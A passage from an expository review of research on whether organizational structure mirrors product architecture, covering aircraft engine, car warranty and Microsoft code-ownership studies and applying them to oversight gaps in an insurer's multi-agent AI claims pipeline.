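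The reasoning behind it is better than the success rate. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems. Companies in this business buy many components from specialized suppliers, and one firm, the systems integrator, has to make the whole product work. Brusoni and colleagues argue that this firm needs to know about more than it makes, because the technologies it depends on develop at different speeds, so a component that used to fit may stop fitting, and because parts of the product can affect each other in ways nobody predicted.

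Integrators may need this extra knowledge even when interfaces are good. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, studied aircraft engines and chemical plants, both modular products. They argue that a modular design doesn't automatically coordinate people's knowledge, so the integrator still has to actively manage its network of suppliers.

In the insurer's pipeline, team E's orchestrator directs the other agents, but that doesn't by itself make team E the integrator. The orchestrator can route every claim correctly even if no one on team E understands how documents become fraud scores. To act as the integrator, team E would need people who know enough about the other agents to ask how each one handles a blank amount.

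### Deliberate mismatches

Nine of the 13 unmirrored successes involve relational contracts, which are relationships that depend more on trust and future business than on enforceable terms. The firms in these studies had many technical dependencies on one another, usually because they were developing something that none of them could build alone. According to Colfer and Baldwin, such partners must convince each other that they will act in good faith and reach a shared understanding of what each expects.

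Toyota, Honda and Nissan did this by running teaching programs at their suppliers' plants, with clear rules for sharing the financial gains. Apple signed a contract with the manufacturer SCI whose enforceable part was Apple's promise to buy parts for three years. Other sections, which no court could enforce, committed the two firms to jointly assess whether each other's innovations were feasible. These methods don't always work. When Polaroid was designing its SX-70 camera, its suppliers didn't respond to its attempts to collaborate, so it made the film and batteries itself.

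These nine cases are weak evidence that unmatched interfaces are harmless. The studies count the firms as unmirrored because the dependencies crossed company boundaries, but most of the partners communicated a great deal. By the test of direct communication, many of their interfaces were matched. (In some cases, shared design tools replaced part of the direct contact.)

The other four successes are mismatches of the opposite kind, in which people had more ties than the product needed. Engineers who work closely together tend to produce a tangled product, but Black & Decker's engineers deliberately created a modular range of power tools, and Sony's did the same with the Walkman. Netscape offered its browser code to open-source developers, who rejected it as too complex, so a team at the company reorganized the code into a more modular form with the same functions. This is a clear exception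 to Conway's claim that an organization's structure "constrained" its designs, since the design changed without the organization changing first, though it took a concerted effort by people who had made modularity a priority.

So a company whose teams don't talk about a dependency they share has little reason to be reassured by the successes. Extra ties take time, but people who lack a tie they need can't solve a problem together when it appears.

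### When customers can't afford a failure

Customer demand can also weaken mirroring. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, studied 177 business units that build complete computer systems on the same Intel-compatible architecture, for which ready-made components are easy to buy. About half developed or modified some hardware or software themselves. Leo counts this as a departure from mirroring, under which the shared design would have led all of them to buy standard parts and assemble them.

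Leo and two industry experts rated from 1 to 10 how much performance and reliability each unit's customers demanded. Both ratings predicted departures from mirroring, after adjusting for firm size, military certification and whether the firm also sold components. Each extra point of reliability demand multiplied the odds of a departure by about 1.9, and each extra point of performance demand by about 1.4.

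Leo's explanation is that these firms fine-tune their systems after assembling them. Tuning for speed mostly uses what they already know about how components interact, while tuning for reliability means searching for interactions nobody knew about, which takes people from several component teams. This fits the payment side of the insurer's pipeline, where mistakes cost money even if every agent meets its own specification.

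However, Leo's measure covers whether a firm makes or modifies components, not who talks to whom. There are also other possible explanations. Some firms may be good at developing components. Customers with critical systems also want spare parts for longer than ordinary vendors supply them, which would encourage a firm to make its own.

### How much complexity can a perfect match handle?

Querbes and Frenken (2018), in *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”*, approached the question with a theoretical model of product development. They used an NK model, in which a product has N components and each component's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others. Overall performance is the average of the contributions:

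performance = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The insurer's two agents show why K matters. The scores are invented. The document agent's score depends only on its own setting, while the fraud agent's depends on both agents' settings.

| Document agent | Fraud agent | Document score | Fraud score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves blanks | Flags blanks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Guesses | Flags blanks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
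| Leaves blanks | Flags low confidence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Guesses | Flags low confidence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The pipeline starts in the first row. If team B changes its agent alone, the average falls to 0.50, even though the document agent's own score rises. If team C changes its agent alone, the average falls to 0.45. The average reaches 0.80 only if both teams change their agents together. If K were zero for both agents, each team could improve its own part without affecting the other's, and it would be enough for the teams to work separately.

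Querbes and Frenken found that organizations that perfectly mirror their product do well only when the product has many components and low complexity. For products with few components and high complexity, imperfect mirroring does better. This is a little surprising, because a perfect match would connect the teams that depend on each other. One plausible reason is that a complex product has many designs, like the one in the first row, that no small step can improve. An organization that fits the current design less closely may try combinations that a perfect match would not.

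The insurer's pipeline has five components and eight known dependencies, an average of 1.6 dependencies per component (K). Five components is few, but it is unclear whether a K of 1.6 counts as high complexity, and any hidden dependencies would raise it. The result comes from a model, so it is better treated as a prediction to test on real companies than as advice.

### New systems have the most hidden dependencies

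Colfer and Baldwin argue that until people understand a system well, it will contain latent dependencies, which are real but not yet noticed. People discover them largely by building and using the system, so a new technology probably has the most. Standard interfaces don't remove them. Leo cites a 2005 study in which dependencies between component teams kept emerging throughout development, even though the firms had standardized the interfaces in advance.

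Hidden dependencies also help reconcile the mirroring and fault claims, because a dependency can arise by accident, without anyone negotiating it. A company could match its teams to every dependency it knows about, as Conway would predict, and still have a system that fails at a connection nobody recorded.

A dependency grid for AI agents is therefore least reliable when a pipeline is new, which is also when managers are most likely to use it to divide the work. Even a correct mark can leave out a lot, such as the fraud agent's reliance on blanks. The insurer may never finish learning these connections, because replacing the language model inside one agent can change how that agent responds to the same input.

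Giving each agent its own team, with a written specification between teams, is a natural way to start and is close to what the firms in the ten premature cases did. None of those cases involved AI agents, but they are a reason to delay strict separation until some people, on the agents' teams or in an integration team, have watched the agents work together and understand more than one of them.

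## Do faults gather where teams do not talk to each other?

To test the fault claim directly, researchers would need to list a product's interfaces, find out which ones the responsible teams discussed, and see which ones caused trouble. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, did the first two in detail and gathered some evidence on the third. They studied the PW4098, a large aircraft engine that Pratt & Whitney derived from an earlier model. (Rowles worked for the company.)

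Pratt & Whitney's engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. Each component had its own team, and the teams were grouped by system. Six more teams had no component of their own and made sure the engine worked as a whole. On paper, this organization mirrored the engine almost perfectly and also had teams for integration, so if gaps appear here, they probably appear in less neatly organized companies too.

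Sosa and colleagues first asked design experts which components depended on which. A dependency could be spatial, structural, material, or a matter of energy or information. The experts rated each type from −2 to +2 according to how much it mattered to the component, with negative scores for harmful effects. The strength of an interface is the sum of the five ratings, ignoring their signs:

strength = |c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + |c₄| + |c₅|

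An interface counted as strong if its strength was above 4. For example, vibration can pass from a turbine's vanes to its blades, and the designers have to prevent this. If the experts scored the vibration −2, the spatial fit +2 and the structural load +1 (these scores are invented), the strength would be 5, so the interface would be strong. The experts listed 569 interfaces, 319 weak and 250 strong.

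The researchers then surveyed key members of 57 of the 60 teams about their technical contact with other teams. For the three missing teams, they assumed that contact went both ways. They found 423 interactions among the 54 component teams. Interfaces and interactions both have a direction, so there are 54 × 53 = 2,862 cells to compare.

| | Teams talked | Teams did not talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong interface** | 180 | 70 |
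| **Weak interface** | 169 | 150 |
| **No known interface** | 74 | 2,219 |

The two maps agree in 90% of the cells, but most of that agreement comes from pairs of teams that had no known interface and didn't talk. Of the known interfaces, 220 (39%) were unmatched, including 70 of the 250 strong ones.

### Boundaries between groups

Most of the unmatched interfaces were between groups, roughly as one would guess from the organization chart. In the supplement to their article, Sosa and colleagues report that teams discussed 81% of the interfaces within groups but only 48% of those between groups, leaving the other 52% unmatched.

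Their statistical models also produced a result that they had not expected. Once they allowed for the fact that both interfaces and conversations cluster within groups, the tendency of the two to go together was *stronger* across boundaries. The published figures are enough to show roughly why. (The counts below come from rounded percentages, so some could be off by one.)

| | Known interfaces | Teams talked | Pairs without a known interface | Teams talked anyway |
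|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | 231 | 187 (81%) | 97 | 21 (22%) |
| **Different groups** | 338 | 162 (48%) | 2,196 | 53 (2.4%) |

Teams with an interface were nearly four times as likely to talk as teams without one when both were in the same group, and about 20 times as likely when they were in different groups. A plausible explanation is that people in the same group talk a good deal whether or not their parts touch, while people in different groups seldom talk without a technical reason. Contact across groups is therefore better targeted but much rarer. For finding oversight gaps, how often teams with an interface talk matters more than how well targeted their contact is. About 176 of the 220 unmatched interfaces crossed a group boundary.

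Overall, teams were more likely to discuss the important interfaces. They talked about 72% of the strong ones and 53% of the weak ones. For interfaces that crossed boundaries, the figures were 54% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. With 338 cross-boundary interfaces, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but teams clearly left many of the strong ones undiscussed. Engineers explained in follow-up interviews that many strong interfaces had looked weak to the teams on either side, so nobody had planned for them.

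Because the PW4098 was a derivative engine, many parts were supposed to keep the same shape, so an interface could look settled even though the heat or loads passing through it had changed. Teams in the same group also often heard about such changes indirectly, from a third team that dealt with both of them. Teams in different groups had fewer of these intermediaries.

Modularity seems to have made teams less likely to discuss the interfaces between their systems. Six of the eight systems were modular, meaning that they interfaced mainly with a few neighbors. The other two, which included the external piping and controls, had interfaces throughout the engine. Teams discussed 54% of the cross-boundary interfaces that involved one of those two systems, but only 36% of those between two modular systems. Some teams said that they handled interfaces with the two widespread systems better because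 these tended to affect several aspects of their own design. The difference falls just short of statistical significance when the model includes every other effect. Still, it slightly weakens the case for the usual advice to build clean modules and let each team work independently.

### Two interfaces that the teams missed

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this. Teams had to keep a Component Requirements Document up to date, partly to break the engine's requirements down to the level of each system and partly to make teams in different groups talk. Sometimes it worked. A team in the low-pressure turbine group realized that one of the fan's test requirements would send high loads through the whole engine, and that it needed to meet a fan team to estimate the effect. In two other cases, teams kept to the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. The document left out loads that passed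 between their components, and these led to problems later.

Sosa and colleagues describe two major setbacks, which may well be the same two cases, caused by missed strong interfaces between teams from different modular systems. The first put excessive loads on hardware in early development tests and damaged it so severely that the company had to redesign the components and rebuild the test engines. The second shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered it until the first engines had entered service. It cost substantially more to fix because it affected engines in production as well as those in testing. They give no sums for either. Missed weak interfaces usually caused only a small loss of performance or durability, though even that can become expensive over an engine's life of 25 to 30 years.

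The second setback was a real oversight gap while it lasted. The excess load reached customers even though engineers on both sides were competent, an interface was on the experts' list, the company had a document meant to make people talk, and six integration teams were in contact with almost every component team.

But two cases don't give a failure rate. Sosa and colleagues trace major setbacks to two of the 70 strong interfaces that teams left undiscussed, but they don't count the faults at the 180 that teams did discuss, so we can't tell whether undiscussed interfaces failed more often. The other 68 may have been safe because an integration team was watching them, or because that part of the design hadn't really changed. The researchers left integration teams out of the comparison because teams that talk to nearly everyone reveal no pattern, so an "unmatched" interface could be one that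 an integration team understood well.

### Conversations that nobody predicted

Many of the 74 interactions between teams without a known interface were useful. Twenty-five of the 74 were between teams from different modular systems, and many of those concerned dependencies that the experts hadn't identified. Some teams were using their experience of earlier engines to look for conditions that could cause harmful loads or insufficient pressure somewhere in the engine. Sosa and colleagues regard this kind of contact as almost always good, because it helps teams find problems before testing reveals them.

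A company that allowed only the conversations its dependency grid called for would have lost these. They also suggest that the grid may be incomplete. The 220 unmatched interfaces include only dependencies the experts identified. If the experts overlooked a dependency but the teams happened to talk, it could show up among the 74 conversations outside the grid. If the teams didn't talk, it would appear on neither map and be counted among the 2,219 pairs where the maps agree. The worst gaps could therefore be among the pairs that seem to have no problem.

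### Warranty repairs at a car maker

Sosa and colleagues had detailed maps but only a few anecdotes about outcomes. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) studied warranty repairs at a major car company, so they had a failure count for every part of the product.

They couldn't use a survey. According to an article in the trade publication Reliable Plant, they needed cars that had been on the market for at least a year, and design work on those had started as much as five years earlier. Many of the engineers had since changed jobs, and the rest were unlikely to remember whom they had talked to. The company thought it would be too intrusive to search email and phone records. But it had engineering change orders, which engineers file whenever they release or alter a part during design. Each order lists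 the engineer who started it, the parts concerned, the other engineers and parts affected, and the reason for the change.

The researchers used these records to draw two networks of the car's subsystems, such as the front suspension or the steering wheel. One shows how strongly the subsystems depend on each other, and the other shows how much the engineers responsible for them communicated. A subsystem has a *coordination deficit* when its technical connections exceed the communication. Unlike a count of unmatched interfaces, this deficit is a matter of degree, so two teams that talk, but too little, also add to it.

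Subsystems with a larger deficit had more warranty repairs. The researchers found this for cars of the 2005 model year and again for 2006. In the 2006 data, Gokpinar and colleagues estimate that one extra unit of deficit goes with 2.44 extra warranty incidents. No subsystem had a deficit anywhere near one, however. The average was 0.115, the standard deviation 0.068 and the maximum 0.291. A more realistic calculation is:

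0.068 × 2.44 ≈ 0.17 incidents

That is about 4% of the average of 4.54 incidents. Going from the smallest deficit to the largest would add about 0.7 incidents, or 16% of the average. The link is statistically clear but modest. Adding the deficit to the model also raised the share of variation it explained from 64% to 70%. That is a larger increase than would normally come with such a small coefficient, and the article's supplement doesn't explain the difference.

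The estimate controls for the subsystem's earlier warranty record, its numbers of parts, engineers and change orders, the share of new parts, the share of change orders that recorded design errors, and how late the orders were on average. It doesn't control for centrality (how heavily the subsystem connects to the rest of the car), because the researchers put centrality and the deficit in separate models. The two are fairly closely correlated (0.52), so some of the apparent effect of poor communication could be an effect of centrality.

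Centrality itself had a curious pattern. In the 2005 data, its contribution to warranty incidents was

3.78x − 6.07x²

where x is the subsystem's centrality. This rises at first and then falls. It peaks where the slope, 3.78 − 12.14x, is zero, which is at x = 0.311. A subsystem there would have about 0.6 more incidents than one with no connections at all. When the researchers divided the subsystems into ten bands by centrality, the slope was positive in the lowest seven and negative in the top three, so the bend isn't just a product of the formula they chose.

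Hopp argues in Reliable Plant that moderately connected subsystems are the worst because they tend to get overlooked. Everyone knows the most complex systems will be difficult and pays attention to them, he says, while simple ones don't need much coordination. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2011) report in *In-house Globalization* that, at the same company, errors recorded during design kept rising with centrality, but so did the resources for dealing with them. The most connected subsystems therefore had plenty of faults, but engineers caught more of them before the cars were sold.

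This matters for oversight because it distinguishes where faults arise from where they go unnoticed. If the car maker's pattern holds for an insurer's claims pipeline, a fault could be more likely to get through at a fairly ordinary handoff, such as the one from the documents agent to the fraud agent, than at the orchestrator. The insurer would probably watch the orchestrator most closely, since every other agent depends on it.

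Hopp also said that inadequate communication accounts for roughly 20% of design problems. Managers in the industry told the researchers that about 40% of quality problems come from design, so poor communication would account for about 8% of all quality problems. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that most defects in cars have causes other than teams failing to talk to each other.

### Calculating who needs to talk

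Software researchers usually measure coordination by socio-technical congruence, the share of necessary coordination that actually happens. In 2006, Cataldo, Wagstrom and two colleagues linked it to shorter development times. Cataldo and Herbsleb tested whether it was also related to software failures in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013).

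The method starts with two grids. The task assignment grid, TA, records who has changed which file. The task dependency grid, TD, records how often each pair of files has changed together as part of the same piece of work. Multiplying them gives the coordination that people require, CR:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

The small T means the rows and columns of TA swap places. For any two people, the formula adds up the dependencies between every file the first has changed and every file the second has changed.

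Suppose Bea works on the document agent, Carl on the fraud agent, and Dana on the payment agent. Dana has also edited the fraud agent's instructions once.

| TA | Documents | Fraud | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bea** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Carl** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dana** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The document and fraud files have changed together twice, and the fraud and payment files once. The diagonal shows how often each file has changed in total.

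| TD | Documents | Fraud | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Fraud** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Payment** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bea and Carl score 2 because the document and fraud files have changed together twice. Bea and Dana also score 2, even though the document and payment files have never changed together, because Dana's edit to the fraud agent linked Dana to Bea's work. Carl and Dana score 4. All three pairs therefore need to coordinate.

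The last step is to compare this with a grid of actual coordination, CA:

congruence = (pairs that need to coordinate and do) / (pairs that need to coordinate)

If only Carl and Dana talk, congruence is 1/3. In the insurer's pipeline, eight pairs of teams share a dependency and four of those pairs talk, so congruence between teams is 4/8.

In their earlier work, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that joint changes to files were a significantly better predictor of who needed to coordinate than function calls and similar links in the code. But this measure counts only past changes, so two files that have never changed together score zero, even if the next change to one will break the other.

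### Congruence in two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb tested congruence on two large projects. In Project A, 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites built a new data storage product. In Project B, 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India wrote the software for a system built into cars, following much stricter procedures.

They counted two people as coordinating if both belonged to the same team and, in a separate measure, if both worked at the same site. For project A, they also had two records of actual communication: comments on the same change request and online chats about it.

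Higher congruence on each of these measures was associated with finishing changes faster, though each association was fairly small. Together, the measures were the second most important factor in project A and the third in project B, behind the developers' various kinds of experience. An earlier paper had already reported the result for project A, so project B is the new test, and it showed the same pattern.

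The researchers then looked at which files developers had to change to fix defects. For project A, they used defects reported after release. For project B, where such defects could mean recalling vehicles, they used defects found in late testing. In project A, moving from the lowest observed team congruence (0.156) to the highest (0.421) was associated with an 18.6% lower estimated probability that a file would need such a fix. In project B, the reduction was only 7.6%, even though congruence ranged much more widely, from 0.009 to 0.891. Sharing a site made a significant difference only in project B.

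Two of the four measures have little to do with talking. Colleagues on the same team may never discuss a dependency, and they share a manager, habits and probably much background knowledge. The finding about teams is therefore better evidence that keeping dependent work together helps than that a lack of communication causes failures. The comments and chats in project A are more direct evidence about communication, and both were also associated with fewer failures, but they come from one project.

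Cataldo and Herbsleb also found that the people each engineer needed to coordinate with kept changing. In an average month, an engineer in project A needed to coordinate with about 27 people, about three of whom were new since the month before. In project B, about five of 26 were new. Team congruence fell over time in both projects as new dependencies appeared between teams. The developers who contributed most in project A partly made up for this by getting better at finding the right people through chat and comments, but the others did not. If a company listed its unmatched interfaces only at the start of a project, the list would soon be out of date.

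### No link in 25 open-source projects

The largest later test didn't confirm the link with quality. Mauerer and colleagues found no relationship between congruence in their 25 open-source projects and either bugs or churn, the amount of code that developers change. They also found none between congruence at one time and later quality, or between quality at one time and later congruence. Any effect would be orders of magnitude smaller than those of other factors, and they conclude that companies shouldn't put much effort into optimizing congruence.

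This result weakens the idea that any two developers who share a dependency and don't talk will produce more bugs. It doesn't quite contradict the findings about speed, because Mauerer and colleagues didn't measure how long changes took. They also measured congruence differently, using messages between developers who shared a file or a dependency.

The setting may matter more than the formula. Volunteers on open projects can often coordinate by reading and changing shared code, so a missing message may mean little. In a company where team C can't easily see what team B has changed, a missing message could mean more. Open-source results aren't all negative, though. Cataldo and Herbsleb mention a 2010 study by Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley in which congruence was associated with better individual performance in open-source projects.

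Mauerer and colleagues suggest that any effect of congruence may appear in other outcomes or at a coarser level than single developers and files. Sosa and colleagues found their two costly misses at a coarser level, that of teams and components. The suggestion is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had tested it on many companies at once.

### Do difficult parts explain both?

A difficult component may be hard both to build and to discuss, in which case better communication would fix less than these studies suggest. Sosa and colleagues say they claim association, not causation, and none of the three studies tested the effect of changing who talked to whom. Gokpinar and colleagues adjusted for a subsystem's past problems, and Cataldo and Herbsleb for a file's size and number of dependencies, but these adjustments can't account for difficulty that was not recorded.

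A possible bias in the opposite direction is that people tend to talk more when something has gone wrong, and a change that takes weeks gives them more time to comment on it. That should make slow work look well coordinated. Cataldo and Herbsleb still found that more complete communication went with faster work, so the true benefit could be larger than their estimate.

Although there were only two engine setbacks, they are better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, because Sosa and colleagues could say which teams had failed to deal with which interface and what broke as a result. Both setbacks come from one engine at one company. Sosa and colleagues expect similar results wherever firms organize teams around a product's components, as car and aerospace companies do, but they say others would have to repeat the study before anyone could generalize.

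For the next engine, Pratt & Whitney's managers set up new teams, or formally extended the duties of existing ones, to manage critical interfaces between systems, including the two that had failed. One new team dealt with how the burner affects the components downstream of it, and another with the loads that a broken fan blade would send through the engine. The managers made these teams responsible for the connections instead of telling the original teams to talk more.

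## Does unclear ownership predict failures?

Pratt & Whitney's remedy makes most sense if things tend to fail when nobody is clearly responsible for them. The best-known test of that idea comes from Microsoft, which keeps records of who made each change to Windows and whom that person reported to.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied 3,404 binaries from Windows Vista, with more than 50 million lines of code in total. A binary is a file of machine code, such as a program or a shared library, compiled from many source files. The researchers counted each binary's failures in the first six months after release and tested whether they could have predicted those failures from the structure of the organization that built it.

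### Who owns A.dll?

Nagappan and colleagues explain their eight measures with an invented company of 100 people. Three managers, AB, AC and AD, run organizations of 30, 40 and 30 people. Engineers from all three have made a total of 250 edits to a binary called A.dll.

The depth of ownership is the level of the lowest manager whose people made more than 75% of the edits. In the example, 190 of the 250 edits (76%) came from people under ABCA, who is two levels below AB, so the depth is 2. If ABCA's people had made only 180 edits (72%), the owner would have been more senior. Nagappan and colleagues expect ownership by a more senior manager to cause trouble, because that manager may not know the code well enough to decide on a risky fix.

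AB's people made 200 of the 250 edits, so the owning organization's share is 80%. Nagappan and colleagues expect a higher share to help, since people in one organization have a common culture and focus. The last of the three main measures is the number of organizations that made more than 10% of the edits, which here means more than 25. Two organizations did, AB with 200 edits and AC with 40, while AD made 10.

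| Measure | A.dll | Expected to go with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary | 32 | More engineers |
| Engineers who edited it and have since left | 0 | More departures |
| Edits | 250 | More edits |
| Depth of ownership | 2 | A more senior owner |
| Owner's group as a share of the organization around it | 7/30 (23%) | A larger share |
| Share of edits from the owning organization | 200/250 (80%) | A smaller share |
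| Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5/32 (16%) | A smaller share |
| Organizations with more than 10% of the edits | 2 | More organizations |

The measures can conflict. Only five of the 32 engineers report to ABCA, but those five made most of the edits to A.dll. The file has a clear owner when measured by edits, but seems to have none when measured by headcount.

### How well the measures predicted failures

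The researchers combined the measures in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

z = c + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a₈X₈

probability = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

Each X is one of the measures, and the regression fits the constant c and the weights a to the data. Nagappan and colleagues fitted the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the other 1,136. They labeled a binary failure-prone if its predicted probability was above 0.5, and repeated the process with 50 random splits.

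The table compares the organizational model with models built from five more traditional kinds of data. Precision is the share of binaries a model labeled failure-prone that actually were. Recall is the share of all failure-prone binaries that the model found. The last column, derived from precision and recall, gives the number of sound binaries each model would wrongly label for every 100 failure-prone ones.

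| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 13 |
| Code churn (how much and how often code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% | 22 |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 17 |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% | 24 |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | 11 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 22 |

The organizational model had the highest precision and recall. Its lead over the code churn model was moderate, with about four more failure-prone binaries found and nine fewer false alarms per 100. Its lead over the dependency model was larger, even though a dependency grid is the obvious place to start looking for problems.

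### How much of this is about organization?

The O'Reilly book chapter *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft* slightly overstates its case when it concludes that, for Vista, the way people were organized is a better guide to bugs than the code itself. Three of the eight measures in the organizational model just count engineers, departed engineers and edits, regardless of who reports to whom. The number of edits is also one of the three measures in the churn model, the organizational model's closest rival. Nagappan and colleagues don't report how well the other five measures predict bugs without the three counts. However, when they used a procedure that drops predictors that add nothing, it kept all eight, so the reporting lines probably contribute something.

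All 50 splits also come from the same release of the same product. The results show that the model can label some Vista binaries after learning from others that had the same teams and managers. A manager would want to predict failures in the next release, which is harder. Nagappan and colleagues estimate that the method works with as few as 30 engineers and three levels of management. A company with five agents and a team of three or four people for each would be too small to meet that minimum.

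Prediction doesn't establish the cause either, since a difficult binary may both attract engineers from many organizations and fail more often. Binaries with many contributors may also fail more often because many of those contributors don't know the binary well. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows, and only two of them had changed that binary for Windows Server 2003.

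### Distance mattered less

If diffuse ownership does harm because people coordinate badly, physical distance should do harm too. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) tested this on Windows Vista, whose developers worked in 59 buildings on three continents. The study classified each binary by the smallest area, from a single building to the whole world, whose developers made at least 75% of the changes.

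In Bird and colleagues' main comparison, binaries written by scattered teams had 9.2% more failures than those written by teams in one place. Most of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of developers. The largest increase that remained statistically significant was 6%, for teams spread over different campuses in the same area. The researchers compared the size, complexity and dependencies of the code and found no sign that the scattered teams had been given easier work.

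Microsoft had worked hard to keep distance from causing problems. Experienced staff moved from Redmond to Hyderabad early in the project, every site used the same tools, and engineers took turns staying late for calls. Managers often had direct reports at several sites. Each piece of code also had one developer clearly in control of it from design to maintenance. So the result may show that distance does little damage *when ownership is clear*, and it might not hold for outside vendors, which Microsoft didn't use for Vista.

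Bird and colleagues conclude that a project would do better with a compact organization spread around the world than with a scattered organization in one place. The two Vista studies don't quite allow that comparison. The researchers adjusted for the number of developers when they studied distance, but used it as a predictor when they studied organization. Any tendency for binaries with more developers to fail more often therefore made organization look more important, but not distance.

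Still, distance looks like a weak predictor of failures even before the adjustment. Alone, it explained 2% to 4% of the variation, and adding the number of developers raised this to 33%. Larger binaries probably need more developers, so not all of the increase comes from poor coordination. But within a single company, the number of developers working on a binary seems to predict failures much better than the distance between them.

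### Minor contributors

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, used a simpler definition of ownership that leaves out the management hierarchy. A component's ownership is the share of its changes made by its top contributor. Anyone who made less than 5% of the changes is a minor contributor.

Suppose engineers have edited the instructions of the insurer's fraud agent 100 times. Carl made 60 of the edits, Dana made 28, and four other people made three each. Ownership is 60%, and there are two major and four minor contributors.

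In both Vista and Windows 7, weaker ownership and more minor contributors were associated with more faults, before and after release. When Bird and colleagues left out the minor contributors' work, fault predictions based on contributions became much worse. This suggests that minor contributions account for much of the predictive power, but it doesn't show that they caused the faults.

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the test on Office, Office 365, Exchange and a later set of Windows data. They looked at single files and directories because a team can't easily reorganize a whole binary. Few people work on any one file, so they used a higher threshold, half of the changes, to define a major contributor. They left bug fixes out of the ownership measures because they considered them weak evidence of who owns a file, but including the fixes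 gave very similar results.

The pattern held in all four products. The correlation between the number of minor contributors to a file and its number of bugs ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. Files without a strong owner had six times as many bugs on average. Some of that gap probably reflects activity, because a file with only one edit has a strong owner by definition and little chance to collect bugs. Greiler and colleagues tried to rule this out with a model that used only the number of edits, which did far worse than the ownership model. However, the edits-only model's precision was exactly 0.19 in every test they report, which is odd for such different products.

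Their organizational measures predicted bugs poorly. The number of different managers overseeing a file's contributors had correlations of only −0.10 to 0.31 with its bugs. This weakens the case for reading the Vista result as evidence about team boundaries. However, most files have only one or two contributors, so there may be too few teams per file to detect an effect of boundaries.

### Shared on purpose, or nobody's?

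Greiler and colleagues also interviewed engineers, mostly from Office, which discourages strong individual ownership. Engineers there change many different files, but an expert on the area always hears about a change and approves it. They worried about files that, to their surprise, several groups had been changing at the same time, but not about files that they knew several people shared.

These two kinds of file can look the same in an edit log. The shared file has an owner for oversight purposes, because someone is responsible for checking changes and can refuse them. The surprising file may have no such person. Greiler and colleagues therefore advise companies to find out why a file is weakly owned before assigning it to one person. Strict ownership also stops knowledge from spreading.

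### Weaker results in open-source projects

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, tried to reproduce the Windows findings in seven open-source Java systems. They treated a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold for a meaningful one. Fewer than half of the systems reached that threshold in the best setting, and none did in the worst. A module's size was usually a better indicator of its faults than its ownership was.

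Adjusting for size weakened the link further. In one part of the programming tool Eclipse, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47. In the other six systems, the adjusted correlations for the same setting ranged from 0.13 to 0.39, and several could have been due to chance.

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Foucault and colleagues kept the 5% threshold even for single files. A person who edits a file once has made 5% or less of its edits only if the file has at least 20 edits, so most files had no minor contributors. Greiler and colleagues point out that a threshold for large binaries doesn't suit files. Many of the correlations Greiler and colleagues found for files were also below 0.5, but they interpreted these as medium to strong effects.

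Foucault and colleagues suggest a more substantial explanation, which is that open-source projects often depend on a few "heroes" who work on everything, plus many people who fix one thing and leave. Code quality may then depend mostly on the heroes. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had already compared Vista with Eclipse and Firefox, and found a link between ownership and quality in all three, though its strength varied. A follow-up by Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-source Software Projects*, did find a relationship between ownership and quality, but concluded that the added value of ownership measures was still unproven.

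An insurer is organized more like Microsoft than like a group of volunteers, so the Windows results are probably the better guide for it. But they come from one company, and size explains some of the apparent effect of ownership.

### When an AI agent writes the code

The assumption behind these measures, that people who edit code know something about it, is becoming less safe. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The usual controls rely on colleagues being able to question the author later, which they can't do once an agent's session has ended.

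Edit logs can also list the wrong author. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) note in *Who Finishes the Job?* that changes by OpenAI's Codex appear under the developer's own login and almost never carry a marker identifying them as Codex's work. A developer could therefore look like the strong owner of code that they have barely read.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed code changes by AI agents and humans in popular open-source projects for 30 days after the projects accepted them. Of the agents' changes, 3.68% needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The data end in July 2025, so newer agents may do better. Agents may also have received different tasks than humans.

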